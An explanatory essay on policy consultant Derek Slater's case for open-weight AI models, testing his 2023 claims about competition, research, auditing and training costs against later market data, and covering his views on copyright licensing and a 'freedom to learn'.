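# Derek Slater's case for open-weight AI models and against restricting openness

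## Who Derek Slater is and what an open-weight model is

Derek Slater is a technology policy consultant who previously worked at Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. He writes about access to information and, since 2023, about AI, including the open release of AI models, in which a developer publishes a finished model for anyone to download instead of only selling access to it over the internet. His fullest argument on the subject is *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from ‘Big Tech’?*, an essay with his business partner, Betsy Masiello. Slater and Masiello (2023) argue that open models are good for competition but do not solve the problem of a concentrated market. They want governments to use such models and avoid rules that would shut out small developers.

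### Career

Slater worked on copyright before he worked on AI. He studied government at Harvard, where he was the first student fellow of the Berkman Center for Internet and Society. He then became activism coordinator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. From 2007 to 2022 he helped build Google's public policy team. He worked there with start-ups, venture capitalists and civil society groups on the campaign that defeated the Stop Online Piracy Act, a US copyright bill, in 2012. He also ran policy campaigns for Google Fiber, the company's broadband business, and rallied local organisations to support broadband laws in Nashville and San Francisco.

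For his last three years at Google, Slater was global director of information policy and led a team that dealt with access to information, content regulation and online safety. In that role, he testified for the company before a House committee in June 2019 on terrorist content and misinformation (Slater 2019, *Written Testimony of Derek Slater*). That September he gave a second statement, also titled *Written Testimony of Derek Slater*, to a Senate committee on extremism and mass violence. He now also sits on a trust and safety advisory group at the Institute for Security and Technology, according to IST's *Derek Slater* page.

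Slater's years working on copyright taught him to look for the established company that will gain from a new rule, and he does the same in his work on AI. He was already arguing this way in *The evolving shape of “The Copyright Wars”*, an undated essay from after his time at Google, which warned that large media companies were still using the law to protect themselves from competitors. He expected the big technology platforms to do the same. Once a government had regulated them, he wrote, it would be unsurprising if they lobbied for similar burdens on their smaller rivals in the name of a level playing field.

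### Interests

After leaving Google, Slater founded the consultancy Proteus Strategies with Masiello. Masiello had led Google's policy work on privacy and economic impact, and later held senior policy posts at Uber and the e-cigarette maker Juul Labs. The two describe Proteus as a "tech policy strategy and advocacy firm". Such firms work for clients, and the author bios on Slater's AI articles list the firm but not its clients.

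Slater has consulted for one publicly known client, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and lobbies on their behalf. The firm disclosed this alongside its 2026 podcast interview with him, *AI's Data Access Question*, adding that the views were his own and that the interview was not part of a paid engagement. It did not give the dates or subject of the consulting. The interviewer, Matt Perault, recalled on air that he and Slater had first been discussing what approach a firm like a16z should take to the copyright debate. The interview follows the framework of the firm's paper on the question, Perault (2026), *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, which names Perault as its only author.

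Andreessen Horowitz has a stake in open models as well as in copyright. A start-up that can download a capable model doesn't have to spend a fortune training one or rent one from a larger competitor. The firm has argued for openness in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, on the ground that open source lowers barriers to competition. The interests of Google, Slater's former employer, are more mixed, because it sells access to closed models but also gives some smaller ones away. Slater and Masiello use Google's Android operating system as a cautionary example, pointing out that it is open source, yet Google keeps significant control of it and the mobile market remains concentrated.

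These interests don't make Slater wrong, and anyone can test his claims about costs and markets on evidence independent of Andreessen Horowitz and Google. The interests are a better reason to look for what he leaves out. The 2023 essay openly makes one large omission. It lists safety and legal liability among the disputed issues around open models, then discusses only competition.

### Writings and talks

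His relevant output is small, and most of it has more than one author.

- Late 2022 or early 2023: the "Copyright Wars" essay for the think tank Open Future, by Slater alone.
- 16 June 2023: the essay on open source AI and market power in *Tech Policy Press*, co-authored with Masiello.
- April 2024: Tarkowski, Keller and colleagues (2024), *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training*, a paper that Slater and Masiello co-authored after workshops on a shared collection of digitised books.
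- 27 October 2025: Carrier and Slater (2025), *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, an article in *Lawfare* on copyright and competition, co-authored with the law professor Michael Carrier.
- 2026: the podcast interview with Perault, in which Slater speaks for himself.

Only the June 2023 essay discusses open models at any length. The later items concern training data, which affects who can build a model. So "Slater's view" of open models mostly means the view he and Masiello set out together three and a half years ago, when the field looked very different.

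### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Take a very small model that estimates the price of a flat from its floor area:

price = w × area + b

Here w and b are the weights. If w is 4,000 euros per square metre and b is 30,000 euros, the estimated price of a 50-square-metre flat is 230,000 euros. A developer finds the weights by starting from arbitrary values and feeding records of past sales into a training program. If the flat actually sold for 250,000 euros, the estimate was 20,000 euros too low, so the program raises both weights slightly and moves on to the next sale. After many thousands of sales, the increases and decreases roughly cancel out, and the weights stop changing much.

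Suppose the developer did this with sales from a whole country. This first stage, called pretraining, costs the most and determines most of what a model can do. An estate agent in a seaside town then takes the finished weights and continues the same procedure on 200 local sales. This is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of data to suit a particular use. The agent's w rises to 5,000, and the estimated price of the same flat becomes 280,000 euros. The agent needed neither the national records nor the computing time used in pretraining.

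A large language model works on the same principle, with billions of weights instead of two. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Carrier and Slater say these models are usually trained on hundreds of billions or even trillions of tokens. People call such a model a foundation model when its training data is broad enough that others can adapt it to many uses.

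The estate agent cannot make the little model take account of a sea view, because its designer gave it only floor area. Slater and Masiello make the same point about LLaMA, the language model Meta released in 2023. They note that a programmer with the source code of ordinary software can rewrite any line of it, whereas everyone who builds on LLaMA inherits the choices Meta made in pretraining. They call what the user inherits "fixed", which is a little strong, since fine-tuning can change a language model's manner and skills a good deal. But fine-tuning starts from what Meta built, and a developer who wants a different foundation has to pay for pretraining again.

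### From closed to open

Openness comes in degrees, with closed models at one end. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send text and receive text. OpenAI's current GPT models are closed, as GPT-4 was when Slater and Masiello wrote. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, but the altered weights stay on the developer's machines, and customers can use them only while the service lasts.

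An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and adapt, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, publishes its models' weights under a licence that allows commercial use and modification, but does not release the training data. In the flat-price model, this would mean publishing w and b but not the sales records. Other developers attach conditions. Meta's licence for its later Llama models requires the very largest technology companies to ask for permission first.

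The most open developers release their training data and code along with the weights. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, does this with its OLMo models. Slater and Masiello cite an earlier example, GPT-NeoX, which the volunteer collective EleutherAI trained on The Pile, a public dataset it had built. Access to the training data lets outsiders do things they can't do with the weights alone: check whether a test question appeared in the training data, trace a bias to the texts it came from, or, with enough computing power, repeat the pretraining with different choices.

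Openly released models have no settled name. Slater and Masiello call them "open source" throughout, though they concede that the bounds of the term are contested. Many people would now write "open-weight". Slater and Masiello count LLaMA as open source even though Meta's first licence for it barred commercial use, a restriction that no traditional definition of open source software permits. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known of those definitions, adopted one for AI in October 2024 that requires the code and detailed information about the training data along with the weights. Most models that people download today do not meet that standard. Writers in Lawfare say "open-access" for models like Llama, and Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, coined "open spectrum AI" to cover every system that is to some degree free and public. The choice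 of term matters when reading Slater because some of the benefits he claims for open source AI, above all in auditing, depend on access to a model's "ingredients" and not just to its weights.

### What release changes

A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without an account, a fee or the developer's knowledge. The largest models need several data-centre chips, but others can run on modest hardware. Slater and Masiello report that by mid-2023 people had adapted LLaMA to run on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. A researcher with the file can trace which internal calculations produced a given answer, and a company can fine-tune the model on confidential records without the records leaving its building.

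The developer loses a corresponding amount of control. A company that runs a closed model can see what customers ask it, suspend accounts, quickly correct a fault for everyone, or switch the model off. A developer that releases the weights can do none of this to the copies other people hold. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. It can sue a business that breaks the licence if it can find the business. It can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests before release, but that training is stored in the weights, so a user who can fine-tune the model can remove it.

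The first LLaMA showed how quickly weights can spread beyond a developer's control. Meta tried to limit who had them, which developers who release weights openly don't do. In February 2023 it offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the files on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies remained in circulation.

That permanence was among the concerns behind the US government's 2024 inquiry into open weights, and it is one of the main arguments of people who fear misuse. It also helps people who depend on a model, because a downloaded copy stays as it was. When developers of closed models retire old versions, scientists can no longer repeat experiments that relied on them, and firms have to rebuild products that used them. However, a company that has released one model can keep the next one closed, and people who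 built on the first will then have a model that they can keep but that the company no longer improves.

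## What open models do for competition, research and accountability

Slater and Masiello wrote their June 2023 essay against two camps. One thought the cost of building powerful models made a concentrated market inevitable. The other expected open models to take power away from the big technology companies. Slater and Masiello found both too sure of themselves. Their own case for open models has three premises:

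1. Sharing code and learning from other developers speeds up the adoption of a technology and spreads it more widely.
2. Outsiders with access to a model's "code and ingredients" can audit it, which helps them find bias and other harms.
3. Models that anyone can build on may become a commodity, so that no model and no maker keeps a lasting advantage.

Slater and Masiello also saw limits to how much open models could change. Mozilla's open source browser, Firefox, pushed its rivals to improve and gave people another choice, yet a few companies' browsers still dominate. They also cited Android, over which governments around the world have brought antitrust cases against Google. They expected businesses to grow up around free models by tuning them or selling services on top, but warned that those businesses could become concentrated too. Anyone building on a free model would also inherit the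 choices made in its pretraining, which further limits what they can change.

They did not predict how the market would turn out. Following the investor Elad Gil, they allowed for a single winner, an oligopoly, a set of niche markets, or a market in which the profits go to whoever is best at marketing and distribution. Because the essay allows for all of these, no outcome could refute it, but its premises can be tested one at a time.

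### Adoption

Use of open models has grown very quickly, though the measures are crude. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Cumulative downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later. Any request for a model's files counts as a download, so a testing program that fetches the same small model every night adds to the total each time, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of staff adds only one. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which need far less hardware than the largest ones.

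Established companies are building on open models as well. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen to review documents, a task for which it had previously used Claude, the closed model of the US developer Anthropic. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, trained its own model on top of Kimi K3 from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. Harvey reported that its model beat both Kimi K3 and the leading US closed models on complex legal tasks.

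Among businesses that buy AI and use the spending platform Ramp, only 6.1% paid for a service offering open models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. That count misses companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines.

### Commoditisation

A product is a commodity when buyers see little difference between makers' versions, so competition drives the price down towards the cost of supply. For AI models, this depends first on how close the free ones come to the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research group's findings, puts the average lag of open models behind closed ones at about three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. The 2026 gap was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's combined index of capability.

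Other tests show longer lags. In cyber capabilities, Epoch AI put open models six to seven months behind in October 2026. Two months earlier, the British government's AI institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, so the longer figure is probably closer to what a customer would notice on new work.

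Closed models cost much more than open ones in 2025, even though open models were only months behind, which should have made a large price gap hard to sustain. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied five months of traffic on OpenRouter, a site where developers rent models from many suppliers, Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average and open ones 23 cents, yet closed models took nearly 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. Nagle attributed this partly to the cost of switching, since companies build whole systems around one model, and partly to worries about reliability, regulation and security, some of them mistaken.

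Much of the token use has since moved to open models, but most of the spending hasn't. In a later snapshot of OpenRouter by the investor Tunguz, open models handled 69.1% of the tokens that could be classified. However, OpenRouter carries only about 1% of the world's spending on running models, and it attracts people who like to switch between them. At the web-hosting company Vercel, open models handled 29% of customers' tokens in June 2026 but accounted for less than 4% of their spending, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. Anthropic's models handled 32% of the tokens and accounted for 61% of the spending, or roughly 14 times as much per token as open models.

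Slater and Masiello raised the possibility of "no durable advantage for any one model or its creator". Individual models do lose their leads within months, but the creators of the best closed models have so far kept their advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI keep releasing new models as free ones catch up with their old ones, and customers keep paying. In July 2026 Anthropic had a 43.5% share among Ramp's businesses and OpenAI had 39.7%, and Nolan reports that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either company. Andreessen Horowitz campaigns for open models, but its survey of 100 large companies also found an "emerging oligopoly" (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*).

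One finding from Ramp better fits Slater and Masiello's suggestion that many users need only a good-enough model and will then choose on price or service. Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced model in the summer of 2026, made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from the company. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one will do. But the other 94% of those tokens came from other Anthropic models, so the good-enough model for these customers was also closed.

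### The Chinese lead

The lead among open models has changed hands quickly, as one would expect from the commodity argument. Lambert and Brand describe an early period led by the French company Mistral, then one dominated by Meta's Llama, then one led by Chinese models. In January 2025 Meta's models handled 37.4% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter, but a year later none was in the monthly top ten.

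Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. Qwen alone had 942 million. Chinese models were still ahead in October 2026, when a single DeepSeek model processed 41 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one week, more than twice as many as all US models together, according to Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model so far, in November. American developers have had some successes, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which drew 17 to 20 times the downloads that Lambert and Brand set as the benchmark for models of their size.

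Open models have therefore taken some power from American technology companies, but much of it has gone to Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. This result is closer to the essay's warning that a few big companies might still win than to the hope that openness would spread power widely.

### Why companies give models away

Open models depend on somebody with the money to train them choosing to release them. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to work out why companies do. They took 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI and scored each from 0 to 1 for openness, averaging six scores for things such as the licence and disclosure of the data. They then counted how many developers built on each model every month from July 2023 to October 2025. They assumed that a company opens its model up to the point where:

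cost of a little more openness = gain now + gain later

A company that opens its model immediately gains extra users, some of whom buy its other services. Later, those users' fine-tuning methods, data and bug reports help it improve its next model. In the estimates, having 100 more developers build on a model was associated with a rise of 0.05 in the quality of its successor, on a scale from 0 to 1. The immediate gain covered less than half of the cost of openness, so most of the motive had to come from the later gain.

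That split is unreliable. To estimate the costs, Jamison and Yu assumed that each user was worth 2.5 units to the company straight away, but in their next step they put the value at 0.03. Repeating the calculation to reconcile the two figures gave unstable results. As they acknowledge, they also mostly left competition from closed models out of the analysis.

Their estimate of what openness does for adoption doesn't depend on that step:

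effect of openness on adoption = 6.45 − 14.92 × quality

For the median model, with a quality score of 0.17, the effect is about +3.9, so more openness brings in more users. The effect falls to zero at a score of about 0.43 and is negative for the best models in the sample. Jamison and Yu suggest that few users can run the strongest models on their own machines, so they gain less from having the file. If so, a company gains least from releasing its best models. Epoch AI's model table lists examples of models that companies kept closed. Meta offered Muse Spark only as a service in April 2026, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Meta had returned to open releases by August.

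### Services and inherited choices

Later events have supported the warning about services around free models. Hugging Face was the first company Slater and Masiello named as evidence of commercial investment in open AI. In September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. Announcing the deal in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive promised that the site would stay open to every developer's models and that nobody would need Nvidia chips to use it (Huang, 2026). The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

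The largest open models also need data centres, which favours the big cloud companies, who can add these models to the products they sell. Nolan reports that by August 2026 Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3, and wanted up to 30% of the revenue.

Dependence on the original developer has grown too. In February 2026, 69% of the new adaptations that Lambert and Brand counted on Hugging Face started from Qwen. A separate sample of US and Chinese open models in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) contained 189 official releases and 1,792 models that other people had fine-tuned or derived. A few developers do the pretraining, and many people adapt the results. Harvey's legal model suggests that a company adapting a model can get well beyond the original in one field, so this dependence is less limiting than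 the essay implied. But Harvey still needs Moonshot, or a competitor, to pretrain the next generation.

### Research

Some research, such as tracing how a language model reaches an answer, requires access to the weights. With the two-weight model of flat prices, someone who could only send it questions could still work out both weights. They would ask for the price of a 50-square-metre flat and then a 51-square-metre one. The difference is w, and subtracting 50w from the first price gives b. But a language model has billions of weights, and no practical number of questions will recover them.

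Even Atkinson (2025), a leading critic of special treatment for open models, accepts such benefits in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, including the ability to study a model's inner workings and to repeat an old experiment on an unchanged model. Atkinson teaches at the University of Texas and was a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI until January 2025.

Researchers use open models widely. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles with software trained to tell papers that used a language model from papers that only mentioned one. Dunivin found 157,446 that had used one since January 2023. Some relied on a single family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, and others compared several. In the first half of 2026, 44% of the single-family papers used an open-weight family, and 87% of the comparison papers included at least one. GPT's share of the single-family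 papers fell from 81% in 2023 to 44%.

Dunivin warns against reading this as a victory for open science. Qwen made up half of the open-weight choices in papers that used a single model family. Chinese open models appeared in an estimated 37% of such papers from Chinese institutions in 2026, but in 9% of those with no visible link to China. Price, language and availability may explain much of the growth. The method also can't distinguish a researcher who examined a model's weights from one who rented the same model over the internet, so the figures measure how popular open models are in science, but not how much of the work needed them to be open.

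### Auditing

The essay's claim about auditing assumes access to a model's ingredients, such as its training data. An auditor with only the weights can learn less. Suppose the developer of the flat-price model had left out every sale from one poor district. The model's estimates there might be badly wrong, but an auditor couldn't detect the omission from the numbers 4,000 and 30,000 alone. The auditor could find the error by comparing estimates with actual sales, even if the model were closed. Having the weights makes such testing easier, but the auditor needs the sales records to find out where the error came from.

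The same problem affects privacy. Atkinson notes that it can be impossible to find where a large model stores information about a particular person. Researchers can inspect ordinary software more directly by reading its code, but a language model has no equivalent lines to read. Whittaker (2026), in *Open Source*, describes how security researchers constantly check whether the messaging app Signal, which publishes its code, does what the organisation claims.

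The makers of the most downloaded models disclose the least about what goes into them. Atkinson counts Alibaba and Meta, whose Qwen and Llama families are the two most downloaded, as "mostly closed", and the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI as "mostly open". So Slater and Masiello's point about auditing holds only for a small group of models that relatively few people use.

### Atkinson and Whittaker

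Atkinson argues that open release does not disrupt dominant companies, because they control the computing power, data, money and access to customers that AI requires. Large companies have more often used openness to compete with each other. IBM put a billion dollars into Linux to challenge Microsoft, and Google used Android against Apple. The creator of Books3, a free dataset of books released in October 2020, hoped it would help small developers compete, but Atkinson observes that a handful of rich companies still dominated nearly five years later.

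Some of the evidence is weaker than the argument. Atkinson points out that the stock market values of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta rose by far more than those of AI start-ups after 2022, but these four companies also make money from advertising, shopping and office software. OpenAI and Anthropic were small in 2022 and now lead among American business customers, though they got there with closed models and investment from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Atkinson also says most small businesses will find it easier to rent a model from a company like OpenAI than to run an open one. That is probably true, but they can now rent open models just as easily.

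Whittaker, the president of Signal, says open source software arguably did spread power, but objects to AI companies using its reputation to promote products that still need enormous amounts of data, labour and infrastructure. Whittaker does think open models can be useful, and Signal uses a small one to blur faces in photographs without sending them off the phone.

Slater and Masiello had conceded most of this in 2023, including the example of Android. They still disagree with the two critics about whether openness is worth much when the same companies stay dominant. Slater and Masiello thought open alternatives could "shape and constrain" powerful companies without displacing them. Thomson Reuters put that kind of pressure on Anthropic when it moved work from Claude to a model it controls, though Anthropic has not yet lost its position. Whittaker thinks the claims made for openness are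 harmful because they distract governments from dealing with concentration directly. Slater and Masiello wanted governments to use open models as one tool among several.

The other disagreement is about law. Atkinson would exempt only genuine non-commercial research, under strict conditions, and hold all other open developers to the same rules as closed ones. Slater and Masiello were willing to consider exempting smaller developers from some rules.

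## Who can build a model, and what Slater asks of governments

Slater and Masiello did not think access to other companies' models was enough, because anyone who adapts an open model inherits its maker's pretraining choices. They also wanted new and smaller organisations to be able to train models from scratch.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) cites Sweden's GPT-SW3, a language model for Swedish and other Nordic languages, as an example of direct public provision. Arcee, an American start-up, used to earn its money by adapting open models for particular customers but then decided it had to pretrain larger models of its own, according to the newsletter Interconnects.

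### What it costs to train a model

Slater and Masiello gave two sets of figures in 2023, the first for OpenAI. GPT-3 had reportedly cost over $4 million to train and GPT-4 more than $100 million, though Fortune (2024) noted that the GPT-4 figure comes from a vague remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Running ChatGPT cost an estimated $700,000 a day in computing, so five months of service cost about as much as training GPT-4.

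By contrast, more than 1,000 researchers worked together for a year on BLOOM, a language model that covers 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. They trained it for 117 days on a French public supercomputer, using a grant of computing time worth about €3 million.

GPT-3 is a fairer comparison for BLOOM than GPT-4, which cost much more to train. BLOOM has 176 billion weights and GPT-3 has 175 billion, and their training costs were roughly the same. The grant also did not include the researchers' labour. If each of the 1,000 researchers gave only two weeks, that would be nearly 40 years of one person's work. Slater and Masiello admitted that BLOOM was far from a "start-up in a garage" and that nobody had built it to compete with commercial products. It was evidence that a public consortium could train a large model, though not one as good as the best.

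The same comparison today starts from a simple sum:

cost of the final training run = number of chips × hours × price per chip-hour

Most published estimates assume about $2 per chip-hour. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, puts the Allen Institute's Olmo 3.1 at 1.376 million chip-hours, or about $2.75 million. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours and cost $490 million. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 250,000 chip-hours and €500,000 for a small open model. VentureBeat reports that Arcee committed $20 million, nearly half of all the money it had raised, to a 33-day run on 2,048 chips. That is about $12 per chip-hour, so the $20 million probably covers more than the chips.

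| Model | Developer | Chip-hours (millions) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 246 | $490m |
| Trinity Large | Arcee, a start-up | 1.6 | $20m |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 2.8 | $5.6m |
| Olmo 3.1 (32 billion weights) | Allen Institute for AI | 1.4 | $2.75m |
| EngGPT2 | Engineering, an IT company | 0.25 | €0.5m |

The chips differ in speed, so the hours are only roughly comparable, but the gap with the leading models has still widened. GPT-4 cost about 30 times as much as BLOOM, and Grok 4 cost about 180 times as much as Olmo 3.1. Slater and Masiello thought development costs were falling, which is true for a model of fixed quality, but Epoch AI estimates that the computing used for the leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

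The number of people needed has fallen much further. Arcee has about 30 staff, according to the newsletter Data Phoenix.

All these sums leave out the failed experiments, test runs and data preparation that come before the final run. *Olmo 3* (2025) therefore gives the time instead of a price, which was 56 days on 1,024 chips from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the whole Olmo 3 series at about 13.2 million chip-hours, nearly nine times the 1.49 million used in the final runs. More than a third of the total went to generating synthetic training data on a different kind of chip.

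Companies show the same pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used stock market filings from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D computing in a year, about 23% of it on final training runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, about 12% of it on final runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, about 10% of it on final runs.

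A company behind the leaders should be able to skip some experiments because it can see what worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's share does not, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. They also cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. If that practice is common, part of the quality of some cheap models comes from expensive closed ones, and their makers are less independent than "from scratch" suggests.

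### Good enough for what?

Slater and Masiello did not expect small developers to match the best models. They thought the outcome depended on whether those developers could make models "good enough for the vast majority of deployed use cases". Customers might always want the best model for some uses, but for others a model might only have to meet a certain standard, after which customers would choose based on price or marketing. A model could also do badly on general tests and still serve one group of users very well.

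The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed by 93 days, and the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

Few customers seem to reject open models because of that gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, in which only 17% named poor performance as a challenge with open models, while 27% named the cost of computing and 26% named security, privacy or compliance. The report also lists work where closed models keep a clear lead. On expert-graded professional tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3, which means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

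But Amazon is not a small developer, and Moonshot is well funded. There is much less evidence about models trained by smaller organizations. Tan and colleagues compared monthly downloads in May 2025 and found 6 million for one of Meta's small Llama models, 900,000 for EleutherAI's Pythia and 29,000 for one of the Allen Institute's OLMo models. A model can be good enough without being popular, but a business choosing between free models has little reason to take the weaker one. A small developer has to beat Alibaba's free model as well as Anthropic's paid one, a problem Slater and Masiello did not discuss.

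Price competition makes this harder. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that by September 2026, AI companies that had competed on having the best model were shifting to competing on cost. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that business customers were holding down their bills with open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI.

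Small developers have done best with users whom large companies neglect. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs offline on their phones. Both examples come from Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, but they are the kind of case Slater and Masiello had in mind when they wrote about serving a subset of users.

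### Open datasets and the books commons

The first of the essay's three proposals was public support for open datasets. Slater and Masiello cited Common Crawl, a free collection of about 4.5 billion web pages that many developers train on. They also wanted collections in languages other than English and data for public purposes, such as measuring bias or forecasting environmental change.

Slater extended this argument to books in the April 2024 paper by Tarkowski and colleagues, which came out of workshops that his firm held with Creative Commons and Open Future. Books are valuable for training because they are long, edited and varied in period and subject. Google has scanned 40 million of them. The first 25 million cost an estimated $400 million, or $16 each. At that rate, a newcomer would pay $16 million to scan a million books, about six times the cost of Olmo 3.1's final training run.

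The paper describes two ways to build the collection. One uses only books that are out of copyright or whose owners have licensed them for anyone to use. EleutherAI planned this for the second version of its dataset, The Pile, after copyright holders had demanded the removal of the first. These books cost next to nothing and carry little legal risk, but most are old. In the United States, the safe cut-off was then 1929, so a model would learn dated language and the period's prejudices about race and gender. Later books can also be out of copyright if nobody renewed it, but the renewal records are hard to search.

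The other way relies on exceptions in copyright law. HathiTrust, a partnership of research libraries, lets scholars run computer analysis on over 18 million books, about 58% of them in copyright. American courts held in 2012 and 2014 that its uses were fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. The courts took into account the controls that stop users from extracting the full text. These controls also make the service useless for training a language model. A collection for training models would have to loosen them, and the damages could run to billions of dollars if a court ruled against it. Google also placed contractual limits on the scans it gave the libraries. Tarkowski and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could remove such obstacles or even compel the sharing of scans.

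They leave open whether owners could withdraw their books. They think a collection that allowed some opt-outs could still be useful, because nobody actively manages most books in copyright, so most would stay in. Requiring permission first would make it far less useful. Some supporters of licensing reject opt-outs. Kaufman (2025), in *Responsible AI Starts with Licensing*, quotes the argument that the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, forbids making protection depend on formalities, and that having to opt out is a formality. If that reading is right, a country that made authors opt out would breach the treaty. But that reading would not help a developer find the owner of a forgotten novel from 1950.

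The paper also raises the possibility that a few large firms would still get most of the benefits. Workshop participants discussed making big commercial users pay into a fund for writers.

### Licensing and the freedom to learn

By 2025 Slater was arguing against compulsory licensing directly. Slater (2025), in *AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives to Support Creative Workers*, made three points:

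- Licences won't save jobs. A record label that owns its catalogue can train a model on it with full legal rights and then hire fewer musicians.
- Artists would get very little. The image generator Stable Diffusion learned from over 2 billion images, and the company that commercialised it was worth about $1 billion. Dividing one by the other gives a single payment of $0.50 per image.
- The main winners would be large media companies, which own many copyrights, and technology companies, whose terms of service already license their users' posts.

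The first point is the strongest. A Brookings commentary also argues that content owners' deeper conflict is with their own workers, not with technology companies.

The second point depends heavily on the example, which divides $1 billion among two billion images to get $0.50 each. If a tenth of that money went to the roughly 170,000 books in the Books3 dataset, each would earn nearly $600. That isn't enough to live on, but it's more than a thousand times as much. A company's value on one day is also a poor guide to what it might pay in licence fees over many years.

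Rights holders answer that the present arrangement is worse. Pasquale and Sun (2024), in *Consent and Compensation*, argue that most AI companies pay nothing for the work their models rely on and may then compete unfairly with the people who made it. The Copyright Alliance, in *AI Copyright Licensing*, calls voluntary markets for training data "thriving" and says licensed work makes for better models. In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for fair payment, including for past use, with 460 votes in favor, according to the trade blog Kaptur.

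To support artists, Slater proposes controls on AI copies of a performer's voice or likeness, collective bargaining like that of the Hollywood writers in 2023, action against mergers that leave authors with fewer buyers, and taxes on AI to fund the arts. None of these requires a developer to license its training data. But they would take years of political work, and licensing is the remedy that courts and parliaments are debating now.

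In the 2026 a16z interview, Slater argued for a "freedom to learn". People may study a lawfully obtained book and reuse its facts and ideas, so he said they should be free to use a machine to do the same. He called public data "startup capital" because OpenAI and Anthropic had needed it to compete with Google. Under a licensing rule, he argued, newcomers would have to buy what Google already has. By his reckoning, users of Google's YouTube upload as much video every five hours as Warner Brothers has in its entire catalogue.

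Slater accepted that developers may not break through a paywall, and that a model that reproduces a whole novel is copying rather than learning. He was less willing to condemn training on pirated books, because he saw no clear difference between a file on a file-sharing network and one on a web page. Authors would see an obvious difference, because the person who posted the pirated book had no right to share it.

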